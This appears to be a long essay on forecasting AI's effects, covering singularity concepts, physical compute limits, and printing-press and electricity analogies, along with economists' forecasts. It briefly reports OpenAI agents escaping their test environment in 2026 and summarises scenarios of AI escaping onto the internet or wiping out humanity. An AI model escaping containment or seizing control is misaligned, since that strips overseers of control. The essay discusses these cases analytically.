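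Vinge's comparison with animals gives a better reason to expect prediction to be difficult, because a less intelligent mind often can't work out what a more intelligent one will do. But this applies more to the details than to the outcome. A poor chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. Vinge predicted some outcomes too, including that progress would become much faster and that humans might die out. He wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

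Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that it would be "hugely positive" for the world. If we were in a singularity in Vinge's sense, our models would no longer work, and Altman would have no good grounds for predicting a good outcome. He may just have meant that progress is very fast, which is compatible with making forecasts.

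In *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject Altman's claim. They argue that a singularity requires machines that improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that today's systems do neither. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so even the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment learned nothing from doing so.

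This is true of a single model, but Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines design better successors, so it could happen even if every model's parameters stayed fixed.

### Singularities in the measure

Physicists once mistook a feature of their mathematics for a feature of the world. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of the space around a concentrated mass, in which one term becomes infinite at the horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates, the system of numbers used to label points in space and time, and that it disappears in other coordinates. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre remains in every coordinate system, so he calls it an essential singularity, though Ulam probably had a different, mathematical meaning of that term in mind.

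Ord applies the distinction to AI with an example about reliability. If a system gets a share *p* of its tasks right, it averages 1/(1 − *p*) tasks per error. Suppose *p* starts at 90% and rises by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Tasks per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

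The middle column rises in a straight line. The last column follows Ord's growth equation with *r* equal to 2, so it becomes infinite in year 5. Both columns describe the same system, which may still be unable to do harder tasks.

The same caution applies to METR's time horizon, a popular measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time. Ord points out that the time horizon could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. A forecaster who sees such a curve heading straight up should therefore plot the same results on another scale, such as the share of tasks completed.

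Steady progress on that second scale can still have sudden effects. Suppose a company wants an AI system to do a 100-step job in which any error ruins the result. At 98% reliability per step, the system finishes about 13% of such jobs correctly. At 99.9%, it finishes about 90%. The company might reasonably hand over the whole job at that point, even though reliability per step had risen by less than two percentage points.

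### A physical ceiling

Black holes can also set a literal limit on AI. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist Dan Roberts points out that AI runs on physical machines, and that enough machines in one place would become a black hole. The essay appears on the website of Sequoia Capital, an investment firm that employed him. Investors may like an argument that makes AI seem less threatening, but anyone can check Roberts's reasoning.

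At constant density, the radius of a ball of *N* servers grows in proportion to *N*^(1/3). The radius of the corresponding horizon is 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the ball and *c* is the speed of light. This radius grows in proportion to *N*, so it must eventually overtake that of the ball. Roberts uses a server that contains eight graphics processors, weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres, and finds that the ball becomes a black hole at roughly 10³⁷ processors. It would then weigh about as much as 150 million suns, and a signal would take about 48 minutes to cross it.

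The physics of stars gives a much lower limit. The weight of a pile that size would crush the servers to a higher density. Cold matter can't hold itself up beyond about three times the sun's mass, so a pile of around 4 × 10²⁹ processors would eventually collapse, unless the builder spread them out in orbit. Even that number is far out of reach, since turning the whole Earth into servers would yield fewer than 4 × 10²³ processors. Roberts puts the number used to train GPT-4 at around 10,000.

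Roberts knows that other limits would apply first. Eight million processors would need about as much electricity as New York City at its summer peak. He estimated that the supercomputers for the best models of the time cost about $100 million each. If the cost rose tenfold with each generation, a supercomputer six generations later would cost $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

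The argument refutes the view that AI could have unlimited computing power, but few people may hold that view if Ord is right to doubt that anybody expects infinite capability. Even with a limit on processors, better algorithms keep increasing how much each one can do.

Roberts hopes that physical limits can rule out the most extreme risks from AI, but his own examples show how hard that is. In one, an AI escapes onto the internet and creates artificial life, and he writes that he doesn't know whether physics would prevent it. An AI system would presumably need far fewer than 10²⁹ processors to design a dangerous virus. Roberts accepts that the limit makes little practical difference to people who think of AI as a technology, even an extremely powerful one.

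Forecasters would learn more from limits that are lower than those set by physics. Ord lists several, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the training data that AI systems can get. Data may be a limit where people have never written down what they know, or can't put it into words. Self-improvement could also stall early because of some weakness in the system that started it. Two companies that started with different systems might then end up at different levels, both far below the physical limits. Nobody can yet calculate any of these lower limits.

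## The printing press as a guide to AI's social effects

People who want to know how AI will change culture, politics and learning often turn to the printing press, because historians have five centuries of evidence about societies that acquired it and nobody has observed a society going through a singularity. They did so long before ChatGPT. Graham (2016), in *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, quotes a scholar who thought the digital revolution might surpass the one that print caused.

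### What presses did for cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. According to *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011), printers had taken the technology to 205 cities by 1500, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. That was quick for the time, but those cities made up only 11% of the historic towns in their countries. Forty of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press.

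Many early printers failed. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the Renaissance historian Ada Palmer explains that Gutenberg and his apprentices went bankrupt because they could print hundreds of copies of a book but had no way to reach the few hundred people across Europe who wanted one. Printing became a sustainable business in Venice, where ships' captains could carry ten copies each to thirty ports, and later through book fairs. Her point about distribution doesn't depend on her story that Gutenberg was stuck with 293 unsold Bibles, which is doubtful because the future pope Pius II wrote in 1455 that all the copies had buyers before they were finished.

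Dittmar used population growth to test whether presses helped cities prosper, because income figures for most cities don't exist and people tended to move to prosperous places. He found no sign that cities that got a press before 1500 had grown faster than others over the previous century, but they grew about 20 percentage points more over the next one.

Printers may simply have chosen cities that were about to grow. Dittmar tackled this problem by using each city's distance from Mainz. Casting metal type required a secret alloy, nobody is known to have published instructions until 1540, and most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg's circle. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, although they had not been growing faster beforehand. If distance affected growth only through printing, then:

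effect of a press = effect of distance on growth / effect of distance on the chance of having a press

Dittmar measured growth as the natural logarithm of the ratio of a city's population in 1600 to its population in 1500. Each unit of log distance reduced growth by 0.03 and the chance of having a press by 0.06. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.58 before rounding, which means that a press made a city about 1.8 times as large as it would otherwise have been (*e*^0.58). When Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg, he found no significant effect.

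The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range that runs from almost no effect to a tripling in size. Most of the gain went to ports, where merchants could profit from printed manuals on arithmetic and bookkeeping. In other cities, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. A city can also grow by drawing people away from its neighbours, so these figures don't show that Europe as a whole became richer. Economists have found no evidence that printing raised the productivity of entire countries.

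A forecaster can't apply the 20 points to cities that adopt AI early. Printing favoured cities with presses because books were heavy and easily ruined by damp. In the late 1500s, carrying them about 360 kilometres between Lyon and Poitiers added 20% to their price. A language model works equally well in any city with an internet connection. The nearest equivalent to a city without a press would be a company or country that AI developers refuse to serve.

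### Did print make knowledge reliable?

In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print, besides making books cheap, changed how knowledge was preserved and corrected. Scribes added new mistakes each time they copied a manuscript, so knowledge tended to decay. A press produced hundreds of nearly identical copies, and readers in different countries could compare the same page and send corrections to the publisher. Because texts now survived, scholars could build on them. Copernicus, for example, could compare ancient astronomers and see where they contradicted one another. Eisenstein argued that print played an important part in the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution, and credited it with making the Italian Renaissance last when earlier revivals of classical learning had faded.

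Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were neither uniform nor trustworthy. Pirates reprinted popular works carelessly, and printers corrected pages mid-run, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio differ. In Johns's view, people had to build trust in print. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who owned each title and searched workshops for offenders. The Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, recorded when it received reports of discoveries so that discoverers could prove who had been first.

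Eisenstein pointed out that a printer who issued a list of errors could correct every reader's copy at once, which no scribe could do. Print probably made large-scale correction possible, and institutions then determined how much correction happened. If so, anyone forecasting how AI will affect public knowledge has to consider what publishers, universities and courts will do as well as the technology itself.

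Competition among printers also mattered. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities. When a firm's owner died early, the firm's output fell sharply, but new printers entered the city's market, which stayed more competitive for a long time. Dittmar uses these deaths to study how competition changed printing's effects on a city, which a count of presses alone would not show.

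### A forecast from 1998

In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Dewar (1998) used Eisenstein's history of print to predict the effects of networked computers, a forecast now old enough to check. Dewar reasoned that print was the first true one-to-many medium and the internet the first true many-to-many medium, with no comparable change in between. He therefore expected networked computers to have effects as profound as print's.

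| What Dewar expected | What followed |
|---|---|
| By 2010, half of American households have a computer and 30% are online | About 77% had a computer and 71% were online |
| Large groups of people write online reference works and keep them up to date | Wikipedia started in 2001 |
| Copyright fails on computer networks | Music sales fell for about 15 years, then recovered through subscription services |
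| Unintended consequences dominate intended ones | Plausible, but Dewar gave no criterion |
| Winners and losers may take decades to emerge | Google, founded in 1998, was a clear winner within ten years |
| Countries that regulate the internet least gain most | The United States gained a lot, but so did China, which censors heavily |

The household figures were far too low, but Dewar called them very conservative and meant them as a minimum. They also came from trends in computing, so they don't test the comparison with print. Wikipedia is his best result, and it depends on something both print and computer networks made possible. Print let readers send corrections to a publisher, and networks let many readers do so faster and at the same time.

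Dewar's prediction about unintended consequences is less impressive, because he wrote that every successful technology has them. He could have made a version of this prediction without knowing anything about Gutenberg. He also believed that the more parallels he found, the more likely the effects were to be similar, which is close to the rule of counting similarities that Bartha rejects.

Dewar noted that Eisenstein mentions the harmful side of print, such as propaganda wars, only briefly. He treated the internet's harms in much the same way, listing harassment, trolls, viruses and chain letters as an afterthought and drawing no parallels with print. Some of these harms became central to later arguments about the internet. A forecaster who takes a precedent from a single historian will tend to miss whatever that historian passed over.

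Dewar's evidence on regulation was also weak. He observed that countries which suppressed printing fell behind, but those countries differed from the Netherlands or England in many other ways. Printers in China and Korea had movable type well before Gutenberg, and Dewar blamed its limited effect there mostly on writing systems with thousands of characters. Those cases are therefore weak evidence about regulation, though they support Johns's view that a press doesn't transform a society by itself. In a later chapter, *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet*, Dewar and Ang made the more modest claim that Eisenstein's work is useful for thinking about policy under serious uncertainty.

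### From the press to language models

In their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher mainly contrasted AI with print. They argued that print spread human thought widely, whereas AI distils it. Enlightenment science advanced in steps that other people could test and teach, but AI produces answers without showing how it reached them. They therefore expected AI to increase human knowledge but not human understanding.

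This confuses how someone finds a result with how others check it. Nobody can fully explain how a language model comes up with a proof, but software such as Lean can still check the proof. AI-assisted science can therefore remain testable. People might not understand it, however, which would leave plenty of work for Kisin's mathematicians-turned-critics.

The history behind the contrast is also open to dispute. The blog post *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) criticises Schmidt and the economist Tyler Cowen for using the comparison. The dates support the objection, because the Enlightenment began more than two centuries after Gutenberg, leaving time for many other causes.

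Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher made one testable prediction, that there might be relatively few very large models over the following decade, with control over them highly concentrated, because each cost more than $1 billion to train. This prediction comes from the economics of computing, whereas control of early printing was more widely spread because the equipment for a press cost roughly four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. A year later, Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) pointed to the proliferation of open-source AI, which had already put powerful models beyond their makers' control. Both could be right, with a few companies training the largest models and many people running copies of smaller ones.

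Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) link AI much more closely to print in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries do, and reject the idea that these models are intelligent agents in the making. They also compare them to markets and bureaucracies. A price sums up a vast amount of information about what people want and what it costs to make, but loses most of the detail. A language model similarly sums up a vast amount of text, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote. Shalizi (2025), a statistician and co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, and calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

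Several expectations follow from this view. Models should do worst on rare or novel cases, because their training rewards good average performance, and this could make culture more uniform. The people who produce information should come into conflict with those who distribute it, as writers and publishers long have. Lawsuits by authors and newspapers against AI companies fit this pattern. Farrell and colleagues also point out that editors, peer review and libel law, which limited the harms of print, came from sustained effort by many people. The first expectation depends on statistics and the second on economic incentives, so neither needs the comparison with print. The point about limiting print's harms depends more on history, and it is consistent with Johns's view.

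Their claim that large models are fundamentally different from agents, and will remain so however big they get, has held up less well. "Information retrieval" is a strained description of a system that solves unpublished research problems in physics. Farrell saw some vindication in August 2025, and *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes him noting that even Sam Altman had started to play down talk of human-level AI. Less than a year later Altman announced the singularity, which suggests that an executive's tone is poor evidence for either side.

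Farrell and Shalizi took the idea further in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They call AI's social consequences impossible to predict and recommend mapping them as they happen, but they also make some useful conditional forecasts. If small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones, they expect economic and political power to be less centralised than if large models keep a decisive advantage. They also expect that if senior officials in China use language models to assess their subordinates, the subordinates will write documents designed to mislead the models, much as they manipulate statistics now. These forecasts are based on how officials and companies behave, and researchers could check them within a few years.

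### One history, opposite forecasts

Writers who agree that AI resembles print still expect very different futures. *AI is Like Writing, the Printing Press, Paper, Communications; Computing; the Internet* (February 2026), a commentator's post, puts AI at the end of a series of technologies that made knowledge more durable, cheaper and faster to share. Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, likewise describes twenty generations of continuous information revolution. In the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024), the media theorist Jeff Jarvis uses the history of print to argue that people shouldn't fear AI.

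The newsletter writer Whitelaw gives a darker account, in which print set off a century and a half of religious war that ended with the deaths of perhaps a third of Central Europe's people. Mass literacy and modern science came only afterwards. Whitelaw stresses how many generations the transition took, but doesn't think AI must lead to catastrophe.

All of them can point to real events. They reach different forecasts because they choose different periods and outcomes.

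| Period | Outcome | What happened | Forecast it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | Price of books | Fell by two-thirds | Knowledge becomes much cheaper |
| 1500–1600 | Growth of cities with early presses | About 20 points more than other cities | Early adopters prosper |
| 1618–1648 | German printing and population | Printing fell by about 80%, population by up to 30% in the north-east | Conflict wipes out the gains |
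| 1500–1800 | Growth of cities with early presses | 7 points more than other cities | Early adopters lose most of their lead |

Even for the same period and outcome, estimates can differ. The 7-point lead in the last row comes from a simple comparison. The lead rose to about 30 points after Dittmar adjusted for population and other differences between the cities, because printers had settled in large cities, which tended to grow slowly. A forecaster could cite the smaller number to argue that the benefits of print faded, or the larger one to argue that they lasted.

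The link between print and war needs as much scrutiny as the link between print and prosperity. Dittmar argues that the wars were not simply outside shocks, because Protestants depended on print to spread their ideas. But Bohemia had about fifteen years of religious war before Gutenberg printed anything, and the Thirty Years' War was also a struggle between dynasties. Print made it easier to organise a movement against the Church, but it is much less clear that it made war more likely.

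The precedent also gives no way to convert its dates into dates for AI. Martin Luther published his theses about 67 years after Gutenberg set up his press. The same interval after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 ends in 2089, but if AI's effects arrive ten times as fast, the equivalent date is 2029. Adoption is faster now, since more than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days, while presses took fifty years to reach 11% of towns. Institutions may not speed up to match. Britain passed its first copyright law in 1710, 260 years after Gutenberg set up his press. If adoption speeds up more than lawmaking does, societies will have less time to adapt to AI than they had with print, which gives some support to Whitelaw's worry.

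People who draw policy lessons from print disagree just as much. Dewar used its history to argue for leaving the internet unregulated, whereas Brookings uses print's side effects, including the Reformation, to argue for overseeing AI. *Critiquing AI from a Religious History of the Printing Press*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's meeting in November 2026, compares the marketing of AI today with how booksellers and missionaries promoted print in the eighteenth century. According to the paper, critics at the time objected that these promoters presented print as universal when it mostly served Anglo-American Protestants.

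### A press does not write or act

A printing press copies what a person has written and runs only when someone operates it, whereas language models compose text and AI agents can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. How much these differences matter depends on which conclusion about the press someone wants to apply to AI.

Like print, AI can be expected to make text cheaper and more plentiful, but what becomes scarce will be different. Print made text cheaper to copy but no easier to write, so it put scribes out of work and increased the demand for authors. AI makes text easier to write too, so the scarce resource becomes the time and skill of people who can tell whether a text is any good. Print therefore offers little guidance on what will happen to authors.

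Eisenstein's argument about reliability applies less well to chatbots because it depends on many readers having the same page. A chatbot may give two people different answers because they worded a question differently, and it may give the same person a different answer a month later. When answers vary like this, readers have no common text to correct. AI companies could partly restore this process of correction by keeping public records of answers and corrections, but someone would have to build that system, which would be an institution of the kind Johns describes.

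The history of printing gives no reason to expect that people will either keep or lose control of AI. Authors could lose control of how readers used their books, as Luther did when German peasants cited him in their revolt of 1525, but no press ever pursued a goal. Farrell and colleagues would answer that large models don't pursue goals either, so there is nothing to lose control of. Whether they are right depends on how AI systems behave, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 are better evidence of that than the history of printing.

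## Electricity and the view of AI as a normal technology

Writers who compare AI with print mostly ask how it will affect knowledge, culture and politics. Economists who want to know when AI will make people richer more often compare it with electricity. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but American factories got little extra output from it until the 1920s. This kind of delay between a technology's invention and its wide, productive use is called a diffusion lag. If AI has a similar lag, a forecaster could expect very capable systems within a few years but little extra economic growth for decades.

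### From steam engines to electric motors

In the late 1980s, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Economists at the time were puzzled that computers were everywhere while productivity grew slowly. David didn't think the two technologies were alike in every way, but he argued in *Computer and Dynamo* that economists would be less puzzled if they looked at how slowly electricity had raised productivity.

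A typical 19th-century factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the work.

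Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Most began by replacing the steam engine with a motor and changing nothing else. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found the new motors in the basement, near the old engines. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts as before.

Later, under group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a small group of machines. Finally, under unit drive, every machine had its own motor. Because wires now carried the power, managers could arrange machines in the order the work required. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, since the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, and they could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

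By 1919 electric motors supplied just over half of the power in American factories, but the productivity gains had hardly begun. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that for about three decades manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. In Devine's figures, output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in ten years.

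### Why the gains took so long

David and Wright think the delay was largely financial. A factory built around shafts could run for decades, and its owner would have lost money by scrapping it early. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until large regional power companies began cutting prices around 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built many new plants around electric motors.

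However, David and Wright argue that changes in the labour market also contributed to the surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages bought 50 to 70% more than they had a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers stayed longer, which suited the new factories because one unreliable worker could disrupt a fast-moving production line. The 36 years between 1883 and 1919 are therefore not a measure of how long electricity takes to work, since the wait might have been longer with cheaper labour or less investment.

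One of the main causes of that 36-year delay is much weaker in AI. AI developers need new data centres, but their customers can keep their existing offices. If firms adopt a technology only when their old equipment wears out, and the equipment lasts *L* years, then 1/*L* of firms adopt each year. With factories that last 40 years, half of all firms have adopted after 20 years, compared with two years for software that firms replace every four years. Applying the 36 years to AI anyway, starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would put the start of the surge in about 2058.

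The need to reorganise work carries over better. The three stages of factory power have rough equivalents in an office:

| Stage | What changed in the factory | A rough equivalent with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Motor turns the old shafts | Only the source of power | An employee uses a chatbot to do the same job slightly faster |
| Group drive | Power for one group of machines | A team rebuilds one process, such as handling complaints, around AI |
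| Unit drive | Layout of the whole plant | A company decides from the start which work people will do |

If the analogy with electricity is right, forecasters can learn little about productivity by counting AI users, just as they could have learned little about the 1920s by counting electric motors in 1919.

The electricity analogy has already been applied to computers. In 1999 David and Wright saw signs that computers would soon bring faster productivity growth, as dynamos had. American output per hour did grow by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that the boom then faded. Electrification, in David and Wright's account, helped launch an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The analogy was therefore a decent guide to how long computers' gains would take to arrive, but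 a poor one to how long they would last. Frey expects the gains from AI to be smaller than those from computers.

### The argument for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also asked whether AI is more like nuclear power than nuclear weapons, have built the best-known forecast of slow change. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argue roughly as follows:

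1. Inventing an AI method, building products with it and adopting those products are separate stages, each with its own speed limit.
2. AI transforms the economy through adoption, not when a new method appears.
3. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change.
4. So AI's transformative effects will take decades.

Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage. Language models are an invention, and a code editor that uses one is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt more fully when they start doing things that made no sense before, such as having software written for one person's needs.

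Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI will remain a tool under human control and that its effects will arrive at a pace societies have coped with before. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI's effects will be minor. They present this forecast as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it, so it can't be given a Brier score.

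The first two premises are hard to dispute. A model that can read medical scans helps no patients until a hospital uses it. Electricity matters for the third premise, because organisations took decades to change even though the technology worked and the change was profitable. That premise is only about speed, though, and the word "normal" implies much more. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* correctly objects that effects may be gradual at first without AI being continuous with past technologies, since AI could eventually do something no earlier technology did. But an economist forecasting growth in 2035 needs only the claim about a slow start. The version on the author's own site, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by then.

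In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani when the three founded STABL, a research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios, so they saw no need to look beyond the world with advanced AI that they described. Now the three take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

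Kapoor and colleagues have also started to consider how bottlenecks could be eased. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Unlike many sceptics, they go on to ask whether regulators could make trials quicker, for instance by replacing some tests on people with computer simulations. This makes the forecast less definite. If governments and companies can shorten the lag, its length depends partly on their decisions, which can't be predicted from the history of electricity.

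### Can AI do the adapting?

The magazine Prospect contrasted the 2025 essay with the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in the same month as the essay. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming early in 2027, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of the year. Governments then set up special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual bureaucracy. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity by about 2030.

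The disagreement is partly about invention, because *AI 2027* relies on a fast loop of self-improvement. But the scenario also depends on the third premise of the normal-technology argument being false. Superintelligent systems would have to plan factories, organise suppliers and persuade officials to allow construction, all within months.

AI systems might be able to do some of the work of reorganising companies around them. Engineers had to learn how to lay out factories around electric motors, whereas an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. This difference is important because it means AI can work on one of the causes of its own slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this view, in which superintelligence removes every bottleneck, and they complain that people who hold it often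 ignore organisations and regulation.

How much time AI could save depends on what causes the delay. Even if AI instantly did all the technical work of reorganising a hospital, the hospital would still have to get approvals, negotiate with staff and wait to see whether patients do better. These steps would limit the speed of the change, as human steps do in AI research. To go faster, people would have to give up some of their checks or let AI carry them out. *AI 2027* assumes that governments would agree to this because they fear losing a race. The history of the electric motor is not evidence for or against that political forecast.

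Starting new companies also avoids the need to reorganise old ones. Much of the gain from electricity came from new plants rather than converted ones. A new firm built around AI has no old procedures to replace, though it still has to find customers and get licences.

Current evidence shows fast but shallow adoption. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. Yet by one estimate, AI assisted only about 3% of working hours that year. Firms have been slower than individuals. About 18% had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026).

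Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that they perceived larger productivity gains than could be measured. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has so far had little effect on U.S. productivity overall and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, but they think large and lasting effects are likely.

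All this fits the normal-technology view but supports it only weakly, because *AI 2027* also describes a fairly ordinary economy until AI systems can do most research by themselves. The two forecasts differ mainly in what happens after that, so small effects in 2026 are little help in deciding between them. A better test would be how quickly firms reorganise once a system can clearly do a whole job. If that still takes ten years, the third premise will look strong.

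### What economists expect from rapid progress

Economists disagree widely about the size of the gains from AI. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who thinks very large gains are hard to arrive at, with Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses a survey to examine what lies behind such disagreements. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

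All participants read three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or days. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption, a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor insist on. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

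The table gives each group's median forecasts for the United States, first overall and then if the rapid scenario comes true. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% at the time.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | Same, if AI progress is rapid | Participation rate, 2050 | Same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
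| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even if machines outdo people at most tasks, the economists expect growth to stay below the 1951–1973 average of about 4%. They expect workforce participation to fall by seven percentage points. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, equivalent to about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to demographic change and other trends. By contrast, Anthropic has published economic scenarios in which growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that such studies are almost entirely about how much AI could help people produce, and hardly ever about what anyone would want the extra output for.

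The economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason such powerful technology would add so little. They cited electrification, cars and personal computers as examples of technologies that took decades to raise productivity.

People who cite electrification should arguably expect a surge in productivity growth as well as a delay. In the 1920s, productivity in the American private economy grew by about 2% a year, after allowing for extra labour and capital. If AI followed electricity's timetable, its surge would begin in about 2058, after the period covered by the survey's last question. If AI spread twice as fast, the surge would begin in about 2040 and be under way by the late 2040s. The economists' overall forecast for this kind of productivity growth in the late 2040s is 1.5%, and their forecast for the rapid scenario is 2.5%. They therefore expect growth similar to that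 of the 1920s if AI progresses rapidly. Their lower overall forecast makes sense if they think that either the capabilities or the surge will come late.

### Where the experts disagree

Two economists can give different forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will become, or because they disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues separated the two with a standard identity:

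total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Variance measures how spread out the forecasts are. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one, then divided each part of the variance again, into individual economists' own uncertainty and differences between economists. For growth in the years to 2030, the shares were:

| Source of variance | Share |
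|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty, and nearly all the disagreement is about the effects of AI with a given level of ability. The same was true of participation in 2050, where disagreement about effects made up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about capabilities made up 0.2%.

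This contradicts an analysis from 2025 by Tom Cunningham, who had concluded that the disagreement was "about the AI, not about the economics". But the result depends heavily on whom one asks. With only two scenarios, the variance between them is

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *d* is the extra growth it would bring. The economists put *p* at 14% and *d* at about one percentage point, which gives 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.2. If they had expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same formula would give 12, and the choice of scenario would account for about 85% of the variance. Whether AI becomes very capable matters little to a growth forecast if one thinks that very capable AI would add one point. For someone who believes *AI 2027*, it matters more than anything else. Cunningham may therefore be right about a debate that includes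 such people, while Karger and colleagues are right about economists.

Karger and colleagues also warn that respondents who imagined the rapid scenario may have pictured different AI systems, so some apparent disagreement about economics could really be about AI. They add that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts closer to the historical figures.

If the main result holds, historical comparisons could matter most for forecasting how long firms would take to reorganise and whether new jobs would replace lost ones. Tests of AI models can help settle what the models are able to do, but they can't answer those two questions, on which past technologies offer some evidence. Two economists who agree on a 14% chance of rapid progress could still make very different forecasts because one has electric motors in mind and the other a technology that spread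 in five years. Electrification is only one case, and a forecaster who looked at several technologies might get a different lag.

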